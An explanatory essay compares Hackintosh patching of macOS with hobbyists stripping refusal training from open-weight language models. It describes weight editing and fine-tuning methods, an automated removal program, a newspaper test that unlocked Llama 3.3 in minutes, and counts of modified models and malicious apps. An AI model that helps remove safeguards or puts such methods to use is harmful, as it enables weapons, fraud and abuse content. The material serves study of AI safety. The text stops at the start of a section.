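# Hackintosh patching and the removal of safeguards from open-weight AI models

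## What a Hackintosh is, and what an open-weight model is

A Hackintosh is a non-Apple computer that runs Apple's Mac operating system. It is usually an ordinary PC, either bought or assembled from parts. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. From 2005, a loose group of hobbyist programmers called the OSx86 community got the Intel version of the Mac system to run on PCs, and they repeatedly repaired their work as Apple's updates broke it. More recently, other hobbyists have taken open-weight language models, undone the training that makes them decline harmful requests, and posted the results for anyone to use.

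Hackintosh patching and the removal of safeguards from open-weight models both arise when a vendor ships a product with a built-in restriction, the product runs on a machine the vendor does not control, and someone with access to that machine wants the restriction gone. The two activities have almost nothing in common technically.

### Apple's licence and the move to Intel

Apple makes both the Mac and its operating system, which was called Mac OS X in 2005 and is now called macOS. Apple's *Software License Agreement for macOS Sierra*, which covers the 2016 version, describes the software as "licensed, not sold", so customers may use it on certain conditions but never own it. One condition is that they will not "install, use or run the Apple Software on any non-Apple-branded computer", or help others to do so. Another clause forbids them to decompile or modify the software, except for the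 components Apple has published as open source, and even modified versions of those may run only on Apple's computers. A Hackintosh therefore breaks the licence even if its owner paid for the copy of macOS on it. Apple has enforced these terms in court against a company that sold such machines, but a licence cannot physically prevent anyone from trying to install macOS on another computer.

Until 2005, Macs and PCs used different kinds of processor, which was a large part of the reason PCs could not run the Mac operating system. Macs had PowerPC processors, while PCs had processors based on Intel's x86 architecture. A processor can execute only instructions written for its own architecture, so a program built for a different one needs an emulator to translate it as it runs, which is slow. Enthusiasts had been building unofficial Macs since the 1980s, and Apple licensed other manufacturers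 to make Mac-compatible computers for a few years in the 1990s, but a PC owner in 2004 had no practical way to run the current Mac operating system at full speed.

On 6 June 2005 Apple (2005) announced that it would sell Macs with Intel processors within a year and move the whole range to them by the end of 2007. Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, gave Intel's plans for future processors as the reason. Apple showed the Mac system running on an Intel machine to more than 3,800 developers and offered them a test computer with preview software for $999. Apple did not mention ordinary PCs. Wherry (2005), in *Macs With Intel Processors?*, a magazine column written that summer, called the switch to x86 the "most shocking" of the Mac's three big transitions. The switch also meant that the Mac system's code could, in principle, run on the computers PC owners already had, and attempts to make it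 do so began at once.

The remaining obstacle was the software closest to the hardware. The kernel is the core of an operating system and divides the processor and memory among all other programs. A driver lets the operating system control one kind of hardware, such as a graphics card. A bootloader loads the kernel into memory when the computer starts. Apple wrote its own versions of these for a short list of its machines and added checks to stop the system from running on anything else. The OSx86 community spent most of its effort altering, replacing or adding to this software. That work depended on the shared architecture, which lasted until Apple began moving Macs to chips of its own design in 2020 and later ended support for Intel machines.

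### Weights, refusals and compressed copies

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. In the main training run, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This stage is not meant to teach the model to refuse requests, so a model with no further training will continue a passage about poisons much as it would continue a recipe.

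Refusal training comes afterwards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of modified models, describes two methods that developers commonly use to steer a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to favour answers that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the second model and adjusts the weights directly from the recorded preferences. Both methods store the refusal behaviour in the weights, along with grammar, chemistry and everything else the model has learned. The model has no separate safeguard that handles refusals, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals.

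Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and most of it is ordinary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions developers who adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Training a leading model from nothing costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so for most people fine-tuning is the only way to have one that suits their work. It is also a large part of why developers publish weights at all. They release weights knowing that people will alter them, whereas Apple forbids its customers to alter macOS. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals.

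Hobbyists often share compressed copies of a model. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding every weight to 4 bits, called quantisation, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. A model with 14 billion weights goes from about 28 gigabytes to 7, which fits in the memory of many home computers. This loses some accuracy, though usually too little to matter in practice. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 online repositories whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had removed a model's safeguards. More than half of them used a file format designed for consumer hardware, but the versions people downloaded most were the larger, uncompressed ones.

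Removing the safeguards makes a large difference. The same study put unsafe requests, on topics such as election disinformation and criminal instruction, to a sample of 20 modified models. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The gap did not depend on the size of the model.

The developer of a closed model, which people can reach only through the developer's own service, has further safeguards. Because every request goes to its servers, it can log the text, screen the answer, suspend the account, or replace the model with a corrected version for every user at once. It loses all of these controls over a copy that someone downloads. The model runs on the user's own machine without an internet connection, so, as Michigan Public notes, the developer cannot see what anyone asks it. If the developer supplied a separate filter with the model,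 the user can leave it out. The developer also cannot recall the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site can delete a model, which hinders casual users, but that determined users can find a copy elsewhere and that nobody can make a user install a fix. Some developers attach restrictive licences to their weights, which gives them roughly the same legal recourse that Apple has against Hackintoshes. Otherwise, a developer controls an open-weight model almost entirely through its choices before release, which include what training data to use, how to train the model, and whether to publish the weights.

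### Two kinds of persistence

Do vendor countermeasures have lasting effects? A countermeasure here is any technical, legal or commercial step by a vendor that makes modification harder, whether or not that was its purpose. Apple's change of processor in 2020 counts, even if Apple made it without considering Hackintosh owners. No one appears to have published a sustained comparison of Hackintoshes with modified AI models, only passing remarks. For example, *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "jailbreaking", now a term for tricking a chatbot, is most commonly associated with Apple's iOS devices.

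(Jailbreaking a chatbot is a different thing from modifying a model. The jailbreaker finds a wording that gets past the refusals of an unmodified model, and the developer of a closed model can often block that wording once it learns of it. A modified model has had its weights changed for good and needs no special wording.)

The question about lasting effects is ambiguous because a restriction can fail to last in two ways. A modified version may stay available and usable (persistence of a copy), or the community may be able to modify each new release too (persistence of the practice).

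In February 2006 a programmer released a modified version of Mac OS X 10.4.4, the system that had come with the first Intel Macs. When Apple reached 10.4.8, hobbyists were still running the 10.4.4 kernel underneath newer parts of the system. Apple had no way to take that kernel back, so it stayed in use, but the newer parts were designed for a newer kernel and users ran into many problems. The practice of modifying new releases also continued, at least at first. Apple released 10.4.5 within hours of the February modification, and the same programmer had modified that version within two weeks. The lag, meaning the delay between a vendor's release and the first working modified version, gives a rough measure of how much a countermeasure achieved.

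There is plenty of evidence about copies of AI models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, identified 3,471 original modified models and found that each had been repackaged 2.4 times on average. That makes more than 8,000 further versions, not counting private copies. The number probably varies widely, with popular models reposted many times and obscure ones not at all. Still, deleting an original will often leave repackaged versions in circulation.

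There is less evidence about removing safeguards from open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports holes in even the best protections currently available for these models. This suggests that safeguard removal has so far kept up with new releases, but it doesn't establish that the next generation's safeguards will be as easy to remove. The main reason to consult the Mac record is that it is much longer, covering one vendor's successive releases over some twenty years.

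A vendor may succeed against one kind of persistence and fail against the other. If a developer found a safeguard that nobody could strip out of its next model, the practice would end for that developer's models, but every modified copy of the previous one would still work. If every hosting site deleted its modified models tomorrow, many copies would become hard to find, but anyone with the skill could make new ones from the original weights. Which outcome is worth more depends on where the danger lies. If the open-weight models already published can give seriously dangerous help, the copies are the problem, and it is late to do much about them. If the serious danger will arrive only with more capable models, the practice matters most. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so there is little time to find out which is the case.

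### Who wants modified systems, and why

People built Hackintoshes mostly for practical reasons. A PC could cost much less than a Mac, especially for someone who already owned the PC. It was also easier to repair, and the owner could upgrade it one part at a time or choose a combination of parts that Apple didn't sell. A few companies tried to sell Hackintoshes, but members of hobbyist forums built many of them.

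The demand for modified models is more mixed. Some users are irritated that refusal training sometimes makes models turn down innocent requests. Others want modified models for their work. In the NPR story that Michigan Public republished, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that models without safeguards are useful for catching bad actors and for cybersecurity research, which largely involves asking how an attack would work. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot. Novelists and players of role-playing games want models that will write about murder, drugs and sex, which are common in fiction. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used "roleplay" as one of its search terms for finding modified models.

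Some people also remove safeguards for political reasons, which have little in common with wanting a cheaper computer. The developer of one popular removal tool told NPR that AI models are simply tools, that very few companies now decide what the models may discuss, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench the current distribution of power. The point about companies is roughly true of closed models, even if one rejects the developer's conclusion.

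Other users want help with crimes. The same story describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a named building, and a cybercrime forum where someone who wanted AI to make scam calls was directed to a tool for removing safeguards. These are anecdotes, and because the models run privately, there may never be good figures on how people use them. The closest substitute is a count of applications built on them. 10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 publicly posted applications that incorporate modified models as explicitly malicious. The rest are not necessarily harmless, since fraudsters can also use a general-purpose chat program, and the figure covers only applications that programmers chose to post publicly.

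## How each restriction works and how it is removed

The word "lock" fits Apple's restriction well enough but fits a model's refusals badly, although people tend to call both locks and talk of hobbyists picking them. This difference explains much of how people remove each restriction.

### What counts as a lock

Under the digital copy protection rules in US copyright law (the US Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*), a measure controls access to a work if in normal operation it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password or a decryption key qualifies.

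A measure's legal protection does not depend on how hard it is to defeat. Psystar, a Florida company that sold Hackintoshes, argued in court that Apple's measure was ineffective because anyone could find the decryption key on the internet. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument in its *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2009). The encryption prevented access without the key, which is all the law requires.

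The statute covers only copyrighted works, so a comparison with AI models needs a slightly broader definition of a lock. Here, a lock is a part of a product that blocks something the product can already do on the user's machine. It must be separate from the part that performs the blocked function, and it must check for something, such as a key or a chip, and allow the function when that is present.

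### Apple's check

Apple left most of Mac OS X unencrypted but encrypted a few essential programs, including the Finder, which manages files, and the login window. eWeek's *Apple Places Encrypted Binaries in Mac OS X* describes how the kernel handled these programs, drawing on the work of Amit Singh, a Google engineer who had written a book on the system's internals. Each encrypted program had a mark in its header. When the system started a program, the kernel checked for the mark and, if it was there, had the program's code decrypted before running it.

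The kernel needed a kernel extension, an add-on that becomes part of the kernel when it loads, to do the decryption. Apple named this extension "Dont Steal Mac OS X" (without the apostrophe). It fetched two keys from the System Management Controller, an Apple chip that also manages things like the power button and the battery, and used them to decrypt each program as it loaded into memory. A PC had no such chip and therefore no keys. According to Darwin/x86's *Mac OS X Binary Protection*, a page that the programmer David Elliott wrote in about 2008, a protected program would hang if nothing had installed the decryption code.

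This was a lock in the full sense because an Intel PC could run the Finder's code once someone had decrypted it, the extension and the chip were separate from the Finder, and the right keys removed the restriction.

The protection was also weak. It used standard AES-256 encryption, which nobody could have broken by guessing, but Apple stored both keys unprotected in the chip. The same keys worked on every Mac, so once one person disclosed them, anyone could use them. Apple added a second protection, a 256-byte poem that its extension placed in memory and that some Apple programs apparently checked for. Elliott found that a replacement extension hobbyists were sharing in 2007 put the poem in the wrong place and left off the last byte. Apple dropped the poem from Leopard, released that October, and Elliott guessed that it was no longer useful.

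Many accounts wrongly credit a different chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and can be used to verify the state of a computer. In August 2005 Wired and CNet reported that Apple was tying its system to a TPM, and Bechtold (2005), *Apple and the TPM*, repeated the story with a warning that it was disputed. Some early Intel Macs did contain a TPM, but Singh concluded that Apple did not use it, in an article excerpted in MacDailyNews' *Apple Mac OS X and Trusted Computing* (2006). eWeek's *Researcher Finds Trusted Computing Chip in Apple Models* reported that Apple had not given Mac OS X a way to use the chip directly. The clearest proof is that the newest MacBook Pro at the time had no TPM, as Leichter (2006), *Apple Places Encrypted Binaries in Mac OS X*, points out in a message to a security mailing list.

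The TPM story persisted, and Singh was still correcting it in January 2008. Elliott attributed its appeal to mystique, since two unprotected keys and some ordinary code are less interesting. The error matters because it exaggerates what the hobbyists achieved. They defeated a protection whose keys any Mac owner could read. Engineers design a TPM to keep its secrets from the rest of the computer, so defeating one would have been evidence that a small community can beat serious hardware security.

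### A tendency in the weights

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it is more likely to decline a request, but it doesn't make refusal certain. It produces nothing comparable to the extension or the chip, because a check for the keys gives the same result every time: a computer either has them or lacks them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the unmodified models still complied with some unsafe requests, and the modified ones still declined some.

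A model can also lose its refusals by accident, whereas decrypting the Finder on a PC takes deliberate effort. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless examples made models less safe. They consider this likely enough in practice that their software, which tests open-weight models before and after safeguards are removed, also tests for it.

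Refusals do resemble a lock in one respect, which is that the ability is already there behind them. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure how much of it there is. They estimate what they call a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with. The "safety gap" is the product of accuracy and compliance after someone removes the safeguards, minus the same product before.

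As an invented example, suppose a large model scores 70% on the test and a small one scores 35%, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both. Test score multiplied by compliance rises from 0.07 to 0.63 for the large model, a gap of 0.56, and from 0.035 to 0.315 for the small one, a gap of 0.28. The large model's gap is twice as big because its test score is twice as high.

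Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real model families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. The gap was wider in larger models. This is consistent with *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which found that size made no difference to compliance, because a larger model can be more dangerous when it complies even if it complies no more often. The measure is rough. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing and would appear to have some dangerous capability. Picking the right option is also very different from guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a stand-in, and say that one with realistic questions and expert answers doesn't exist and might be dangerous to publish.

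AI developers build locks outside the weights. A filter, for example, is separate from the model and lets through whatever passes its test. On a downloaded copy the filter is optional, rather as if Apple had let users choose whether to install "Dont Steal Mac OS X". Running a model at home therefore removes the safeguards most like Apple's lock but keeps refusal training, which isn't a lock and is downloaded as part of the weights.

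### Three hard cases

Some obstacles that look like deliberate locks are only incompatibilities. In October 2005 Apple sent developers an update, 10.4.3, that required the NX bit, a processor feature that many PCs lacked. It lets an operating system mark parts of memory as data that the processor must never run as instructions. Elliott, writing on Darwin/x86, describes a clearer example. As the kernel starts, it reads a number related to the processor's speed and divides by it. In VMware's virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer in software, that number was zero, so the kernel crashed.

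This was an incompatibility, because Apple's programmers had written for the few processors Apple used. Apple had not forbidden anything, and no key would have helped. Even if Apple chose a feature knowing that it would shut PCs out, the obstacle is still an incompatibility, because the definition depends on how the obstacle works and not on motive. Such a choice is also a countermeasure. The community had to defeat Apple's lock more or less once, but new releases brought new incompatibilities for years, and dealing with those was most of the work.

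Data filtering aims to produce a model that never learned, for example, how to make a nerve agent, and so has no such knowledge to suppress. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether knowledge is absent or only suppressed. Developers have tried to make finished models "unlearn" dangerous material, but Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which further training brought the unlearned abilities back. Presumably, much of the knowledge had never been removed.

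The account checks and filters on a closed model restrict the use of a system that runs on the company's own servers. Users never have the weights, so even a successful jailbreak leaves them with no model to modify. The Mac comparison therefore applies only to models whose weights have left the developer's control, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them.

### From patching the kernel to imitating the firmware

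In 2006, programmers usually got a new release of the Mac system running on a PC by altering Apple's kernel, removing or replacing instructions that failed on PCs. Hobbyists then combined the altered kernel with extra drivers on modified installation discs, which they called distributions. Some early distributions also contained decrypted copies of the encrypted programs. Programmers had to repeat the alterations for every new kernel Apple released, and users who installed Apple's updates in the ordinary way were liable to break their machines.

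One of the main things a PC lacked was the right firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system starts. Intel Macs used a new kind called the Extensible Firmware Interface (EFI), while almost all PCs still used the older BIOS. The Mac kernel needed certain tables of information that EFI provides, so early patches changed the kernel to work without them.

Elliott wanted to run Darwin, the open-source core of the Mac system, and began by studying the hobbyists' patches to find out which were necessary. On a PC with a suitable Intel processor and chipset, hardly any were. The kernel relied on its bootloader to describe the machine, and it would start unmodified if the bootloader gave it a better description.

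Apple had already published much of the code that was needed. In April 2005, two months before it announced the move to Intel, it released a version of Darwin that ran on ordinary PCs, along with the source code of a PC bootloader, as OS/2 Museum's *How Apple Created Hackintosh, Part I* recounts. Boot-132 was the last version of the bootloader that Apple published. According to Elliott's notes in Darwin/x86's *Project Status* (2008), it did not report the speed of the connection between the processor and the rest of the machine, and it left the entries for the EFI tables blank, which made the kernel crash. In November 2007 Elliott published a version that filled in those entries with fake tables. The functions the tables pointed to did almost nothing, but the kernel only needed to find them and never seemed to call them.

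That same month, a group led by a pseudonymous Russian programmer used Elliott's code to start the full Mac system, with Apple's own kernel, on ordinary PCs. Elliott had taken the idea partly from a screenshot on the same programmer's website. Elliott was testing on a MacBook Pro, having read Apple's licence as forbidding anything else.

By June 2008 the modified Boot-132 could start a PC from Apple's retail Leopard disc. It could also pass the kernel extra drivers from a separate file, without changing Apple's files. When several drivers could run a device, the Mac system used the closest match, so an added driver could override Apple's without anyone deleting the original. Elliott wrote that the method, unlike the ones hobbyists were then using, "does not break when Apple updates the OS".

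Later bootloaders extended the idea. Chameleon, which descended from Elliott's version, could start Snow Leopard in 2009 and also described the PC's graphics and network hardware in a form the Mac system would accept. Around 2011, PC makers began to adopt a form of EFI. Clover, which grew out of a discussion among hobbyists in March 2011, could either imitate Mac firmware completely or use the PC's own firmware and correct the parts that Apple's system would reject. OpenCore, begun in 2019, also supported features designed for genuine Macs, such as Apple's disk encryption and its Secure Boot, which checks the operating system as the computer starts.

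Imitation outlasted patching because Apple could not easily change the information the kernel needed from the firmware, whereas the code that patches modified changed with every release. A new version of the system had to start on Macs that were several years old, whose firmware still described the machine in the same way, so it would also start on a PC that gave the same description. Elliott wondered whether Apple could stop PCs without also stopping Macs. Apple could have scrambled the encryption in some new way, but Elliott thought this would be "a lot of work for a lot of nothing", and observed that Apple had so far usually removed protections once people had broken them.

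Another programmer wrote code that let a virtual machine imitate Apple's chip, so Apple's own extension decrypted the programs as it would on a Mac.

A bootloader can make a PC appear to the kernel to have Apple's firmware, but it can't add features the processor lacks. Elliott warned that an AMD machine would reboot almost immediately if its owner tried to start Apple's unaltered kernel. Owners of AMD processors still needed patches long after most Intel users had stopped thinking about them.

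### Changing a model

A model's refusals don't depend on information about the computer it runs on, so imitating firmware won't remove them. Removing them permanently requires changing the model itself. Dombrowski and colleagues describe two broad ways to change the weights, further training and direct edits without training. They also describe a third approach, which leaves the weights alone and interferes with the model's internal state while it runs.

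Each new model therefore needs its own modification, as in the patching Mac hobbyists used to do, but more of the work carries over from one release to the next. When Apple issued a new kernel, somebody had to find out what had changed. Open-weight models are much more alike, so a method that works on one will often work on the next with little adjustment, which makes the process easy to automate. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, could apply the same software to models from two companies on different continents.

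In November 2025 a publicly available program automated the removal of refusals, which had previously required some knowledge of machine learning. The program requires very little, and its developer says that people have since used it to make more than 3,500 modified models. The best-known demonstration is a May 2026 investigation by the Financial Times and the security company Alice, which The Irish Times also published as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used the program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, with no specialist hardware. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, produced code for stealing credit card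 details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that the job might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" and was now much easier for the average person. The newspaper's test supports this, since a reporter succeeded. The test shows less about how much harm the results could do, because the newspaper reported that the models answered but didn't evaluate the answers. Some retellings go beyond this evidence. The law firm Akerman, for example, wrote that the modified Llama had generated "functional malware", but the newspaper didn't report testing whether any of the code worked.

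In the same story, the program's developer says that it took 90 minutes from the release of Google's Gemma 4 to produce a version without safeguards. This is a better measure of the lag between release and removal than the ten minutes for Llama 3.3, which was well over a year old by then and which the program already supported. The Mac community's equivalent lag in February 2006, for a minor update, was a little under two weeks.

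People who don't want to remove safeguards themselves can now pay someone else to do it. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that a startup in Palo Alto launched a model at the end of August with many of the usual safeguards missing. The startup built it on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released earlier that month.

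### What modification costs in function

Hackintosh owners usually lost some speed, hardware support or features. Some early Intel and AMD processors lacked SSE3, a set of instructions that parts of the Mac system used. Programmers wrote kernels that carried out each missing instruction as a series of older ones, so the computers ran, but more slowly. A graphics card or Wi-Fi adapter that no Mac had contained might have no driver, and when Apple dropped support for parts used in older Macs, PCs with the same parts lost support too. In recent versions of the system, a few features, such as controlling an iPhone from the Mac's screen, required an Apple security chip that no PC has.

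Apple raised these defects in court. In its *Order Granting Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2009), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Mac system had "decreased functionality and quality" on Psystar's computers and that customers tended to blame Apple for it. Apple had an incentive to stress the problem, and the evidence consisted of declarations that Psystar did not dispute, so it does not show how large the loss was. Psystar was also selling finished machines to the general public, whereas a hobbyist who chose every part for its compatibility could get considerably better results.

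Damage to a modified model is harder to see. Nothing stops working, and the model needs no more memory and runs at the same speed, but changing the weights to remove refusals can also damage other abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues tested for this by asking models harmless, open-ended questions before and after modification. Editing the weights directly preserved the quality of the answers better than further training did. It also takes less computing power, which weakens the hope that modified models would be too poor to be worth making. Another language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored the answers, and it is probably better at noticing rambling or broken text than at catching a small mistake in chemistry.

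## Who makes modified copies and who spreads them

Modified software depends on people who solve the technical problem, people who package the solution for those who don't understand it, and people who want to use it. In both the OSx86 community and its counterpart for AI models, only a few people solve the technical problems. Modifying new releases depends on them, because a new release may need a new solution. Keeping old modified copies available depends more on the people who package and repost them, which takes much less skill.

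### Kernel authors and installer discs

Three pseudonymous programmers made the altered kernels for seven successive builds of Leopard, the Mac operating system that Apple released in October 2007. One of them handled a single build, and the other two handled three each. A group of programmers later took over the work.

Most hobbyists came across these kernels only inside a distribution, or modified installation disc. Five especially popular distributions from around that time all relied on kernels from the same few people. Their users needed a compatible PC and some patience, but didn't have to know what needed changing in Apple's kernel.

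Owners of AMD processors relied on even fewer people, since Apple's kernel wouldn't run on their machines. One developer's distribution of Yosemite, the 2014 version, used AMD kernels by three other people. A year earlier, AMD owners had waited about two months for a distribution of Mavericks. It was the only free one for that version, because an established rival team had decided to support only particular hardware and ask for donations.

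Cult of Mac's *State of the Hackintosh 2014*, a survey of the hobby, describes the whole scene as dependent on a few talented hackers. A reader complained in the comments that the owner of one popular forum had never made any real contribution, and that hardly anyone except coders and enthusiasts knew this. The complaint may be unfair, but it is understandable, since most users only ever dealt with the packagers.

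Distributions mattered less once bootloaders could start a PC from Apple's own installer. Cult of Mac reported that by 2014 a newer bootloader made its corrections as the system loaded, so users could install Apple's updates without losing their custom drivers. The February 2019 Vice essay *Are Hackintosh Users More Passionate About the Mac Than Apple?* treats downloading an altered copy of the system as a practice from the early days. By then, hobbyists usually got the system from Apple and only the bootloader and some drivers from each other.

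Packaging therefore came to consist largely of giving advice. One large forum published a monthly buyer's guide, since a PC built from well-supported parts needed much less work afterwards. According to Vice, the same forum's moderators could spend days on one newcomer's problem, asking for diagnostic files and pointing to the list of frequently asked questions. Every combination of parts could fail in its own way, so each user still had a lot to do even with a perfect bootloader. By contrast, a modified AI model that fits in a computer's memory will work much as it does on any other computer, without further troubleshooting by the person who downloads it.

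### How many people used a Hackintosh

There is no credible estimate of the number of Hackintosh enthusiasts. The only figure in circulation comes from the anonymous owner of a Hackintosh forum, who told Cult of Mac in 2014 that there could be up to 2 million active enthusiasts. He based this on the number of registered accounts on his forum and others like it.

Registered accounts are a poor guide to the number of active users. Many people must have joined several forums, and others presumably registered to ask one question and then gave up or bought a Mac. The forum owner said that the scene had lost a lot of people and that only real enthusiasts were still active, but people who drift away from a forum seldom delete their accounts. On one captured page, OSXLatitude, another of the forums he counted, listed 103,136 members, none of whom was online. The most it had ever had online at once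 was 7,298, about 7% of the membership. Plenty of people must also have followed a guide without registering anywhere, and account totals leave them out. Vice calls the community "relatively small", which is probably right, but gives no figure.

The number of Hackintosh users is unknown, but it matters less than it might seem for judging whether the practice could persist. Whether there were 200,000 users or 2 million, they waited for the same few people to update the patches whenever Apple changed the kernel.

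### A few methods and many uploads

Most people who upload modified models are closer to the makers of Hackintosh distributions than to the kernel authors, because they apply a method that someone else worked out.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of models without safeguards and their use in cybercrime, provides some evidence that many modified models are made with the same few tools. Lin, Li and colleagues identified 548 models whose makers had removed refusals by editing the weights directly. The makers of 180 of these named the script they had used, and they named only six scripts in total. Makers also named the tool they had used for 583 merged models, which blend the weights of several models, and 538 of these models were made with the same tool.

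10a Labs provides the fullest account of who makes modified copies and who spreads them. It searched the main hosting site for AI models using 43 keywords that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 that suggest this only in context, along with Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. The search produced 17,727 candidate repositories, which are folders of files that usually hold one model each.

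OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates. It classed 3,471 as originals, meaning that the publisher had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 as compressed redistributions of an existing modified model. It also found 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. It rejected the other 5,367, about 30% of the total, as irrelevant.

At least 1,055 accounts had published originals and at least 1,011 had published redistributions. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) published only one model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals.

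Output rose after November 2025, when the program that automates the removal of refusals appeared. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after, while the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. About 49% of people who used the program stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who removed safeguards by further training.

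The program probably doesn't explain the whole rise. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the originals published in early 2026 to it, which would be a little over 180 of the 338 a month. For the other 155 or so, the makers used other methods or didn't name one, and that is still far more than the earlier average of 89 a month. Some of these may also have come from the program, since 21% of all the originals carried no sign of how they were made. The earlier average also covers nearly two years of growth, so monthly output just before the program appeared was presumably higher than 89.

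A cruder count that doesn't rely on GPT-5 supports the same conclusion. NPR reported in May 2026 that the main hosting site listed more than 6,000 models modified by directly editing their weights, up from about 600 in 2024. Still, the program seems to have helped model producers in roughly the same way the bootloaders helped Hackintosh builders. With it, they can start from the developer's own release and don't need anyone else's modified copy.

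### The redistributors

Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed redistributions, or about 52%.

The largest account, with 2,905 redistributions, takes requests from the public and automates much of the work. Its request pages contain around 3,000 discussions, and modified models make up 80% of its output. A second account, no longer on the hosting site, published 936, choosing models by searching their descriptions for telltale words. The third published the remaining 364. It has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them modified, and its owner claims to belong to the team behind the largest account. If so, those two accounts are one operation, responsible for 40% of all the redistributions.

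There was little sign that producers and redistributors planned anything together. Redistributors mostly converted what producers had made public, often on request, which is an ordinary service. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models, gives the example of an IBM language model with 146 recorded derivatives, a category that covers compressed, fine-tuned and merged versions. Someone who converts thousands of models for home computers will end up converting some modified ones, regardless of any opinion about safeguards.

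Businesses use the same arrangement. 10a Labs describes how a company that sells access to AI models commissioned a modified one from a well-known producer. Hobbyists who redistribute models then made 73 repackaged versions of it.

### Who builds on modified models

10a Labs also searched a large code-sharing site for software that uses modified models. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that include a modified model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of these applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools each made up 16%.

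Thirty percent of the applications used a single family of modified models. 10a Labs attributed this mainly to a popular registry of ready-to-run models that offered the family by default, so a programmer could install it with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned the registry, while those for 14% mentioned downloading a model directly from the main hosting site.

The timing also suggests that convenience mattered more than supply. Programmers were publishing about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to speed up in mid-2025, months before the automated removal program set off the surge in new models. Programmers already had more modified models than they could use, but they lacked an easy way to install one.

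The 25% of applications classed as explicitly malicious were 411 applications designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that takes advantage of missing safeguards. The other 1,232 were all classed as "ambiguous" because they could serve either good or bad purposes. None were classed as harmless, although the ambiguous group presumably includes many ordinary tools for summarising documents.

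Lin and colleagues found very different proportions. Two security professionals reviewed applications on the same kind of site by hand and found 229 that used models without safeguards. They judged only 14 of these (about 6%) to be designed for malicious services: 11 for sexual role-play and three for sexual storytelling. Of 52 websites that ran on such models, however, 43 (83%) offered a service that the researchers classed as malicious. The researchers had found these websites by searching directories of AI services for words such as "uncensored" and by taking every entry in two directories of sexual chatbots, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

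The malicious share is therefore 6%, 25% or 83%, depending on where one looks and whether erotic fiction counts as malicious. None of these figures measures how often people use the applications, and some of the 1,643 may be used only by the programmer who wrote them.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about models without safeguards. Twenty promoted finished applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. Hackintosh moderators helped beginners in a similar way, but with better intentions.

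### How far the counts can be trusted

10a Labs acknowledges weaknesses in its figures. GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody compared its decisions with human ones, so the error rate is unknown. The model counts come almost entirely from one hosting site, so they omit private copies and several Chinese platforms. They also give a repository with no downloads the same weight as one with a million.

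*Uncensored AI in the Wild* and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked at the same hosting site with different methods.

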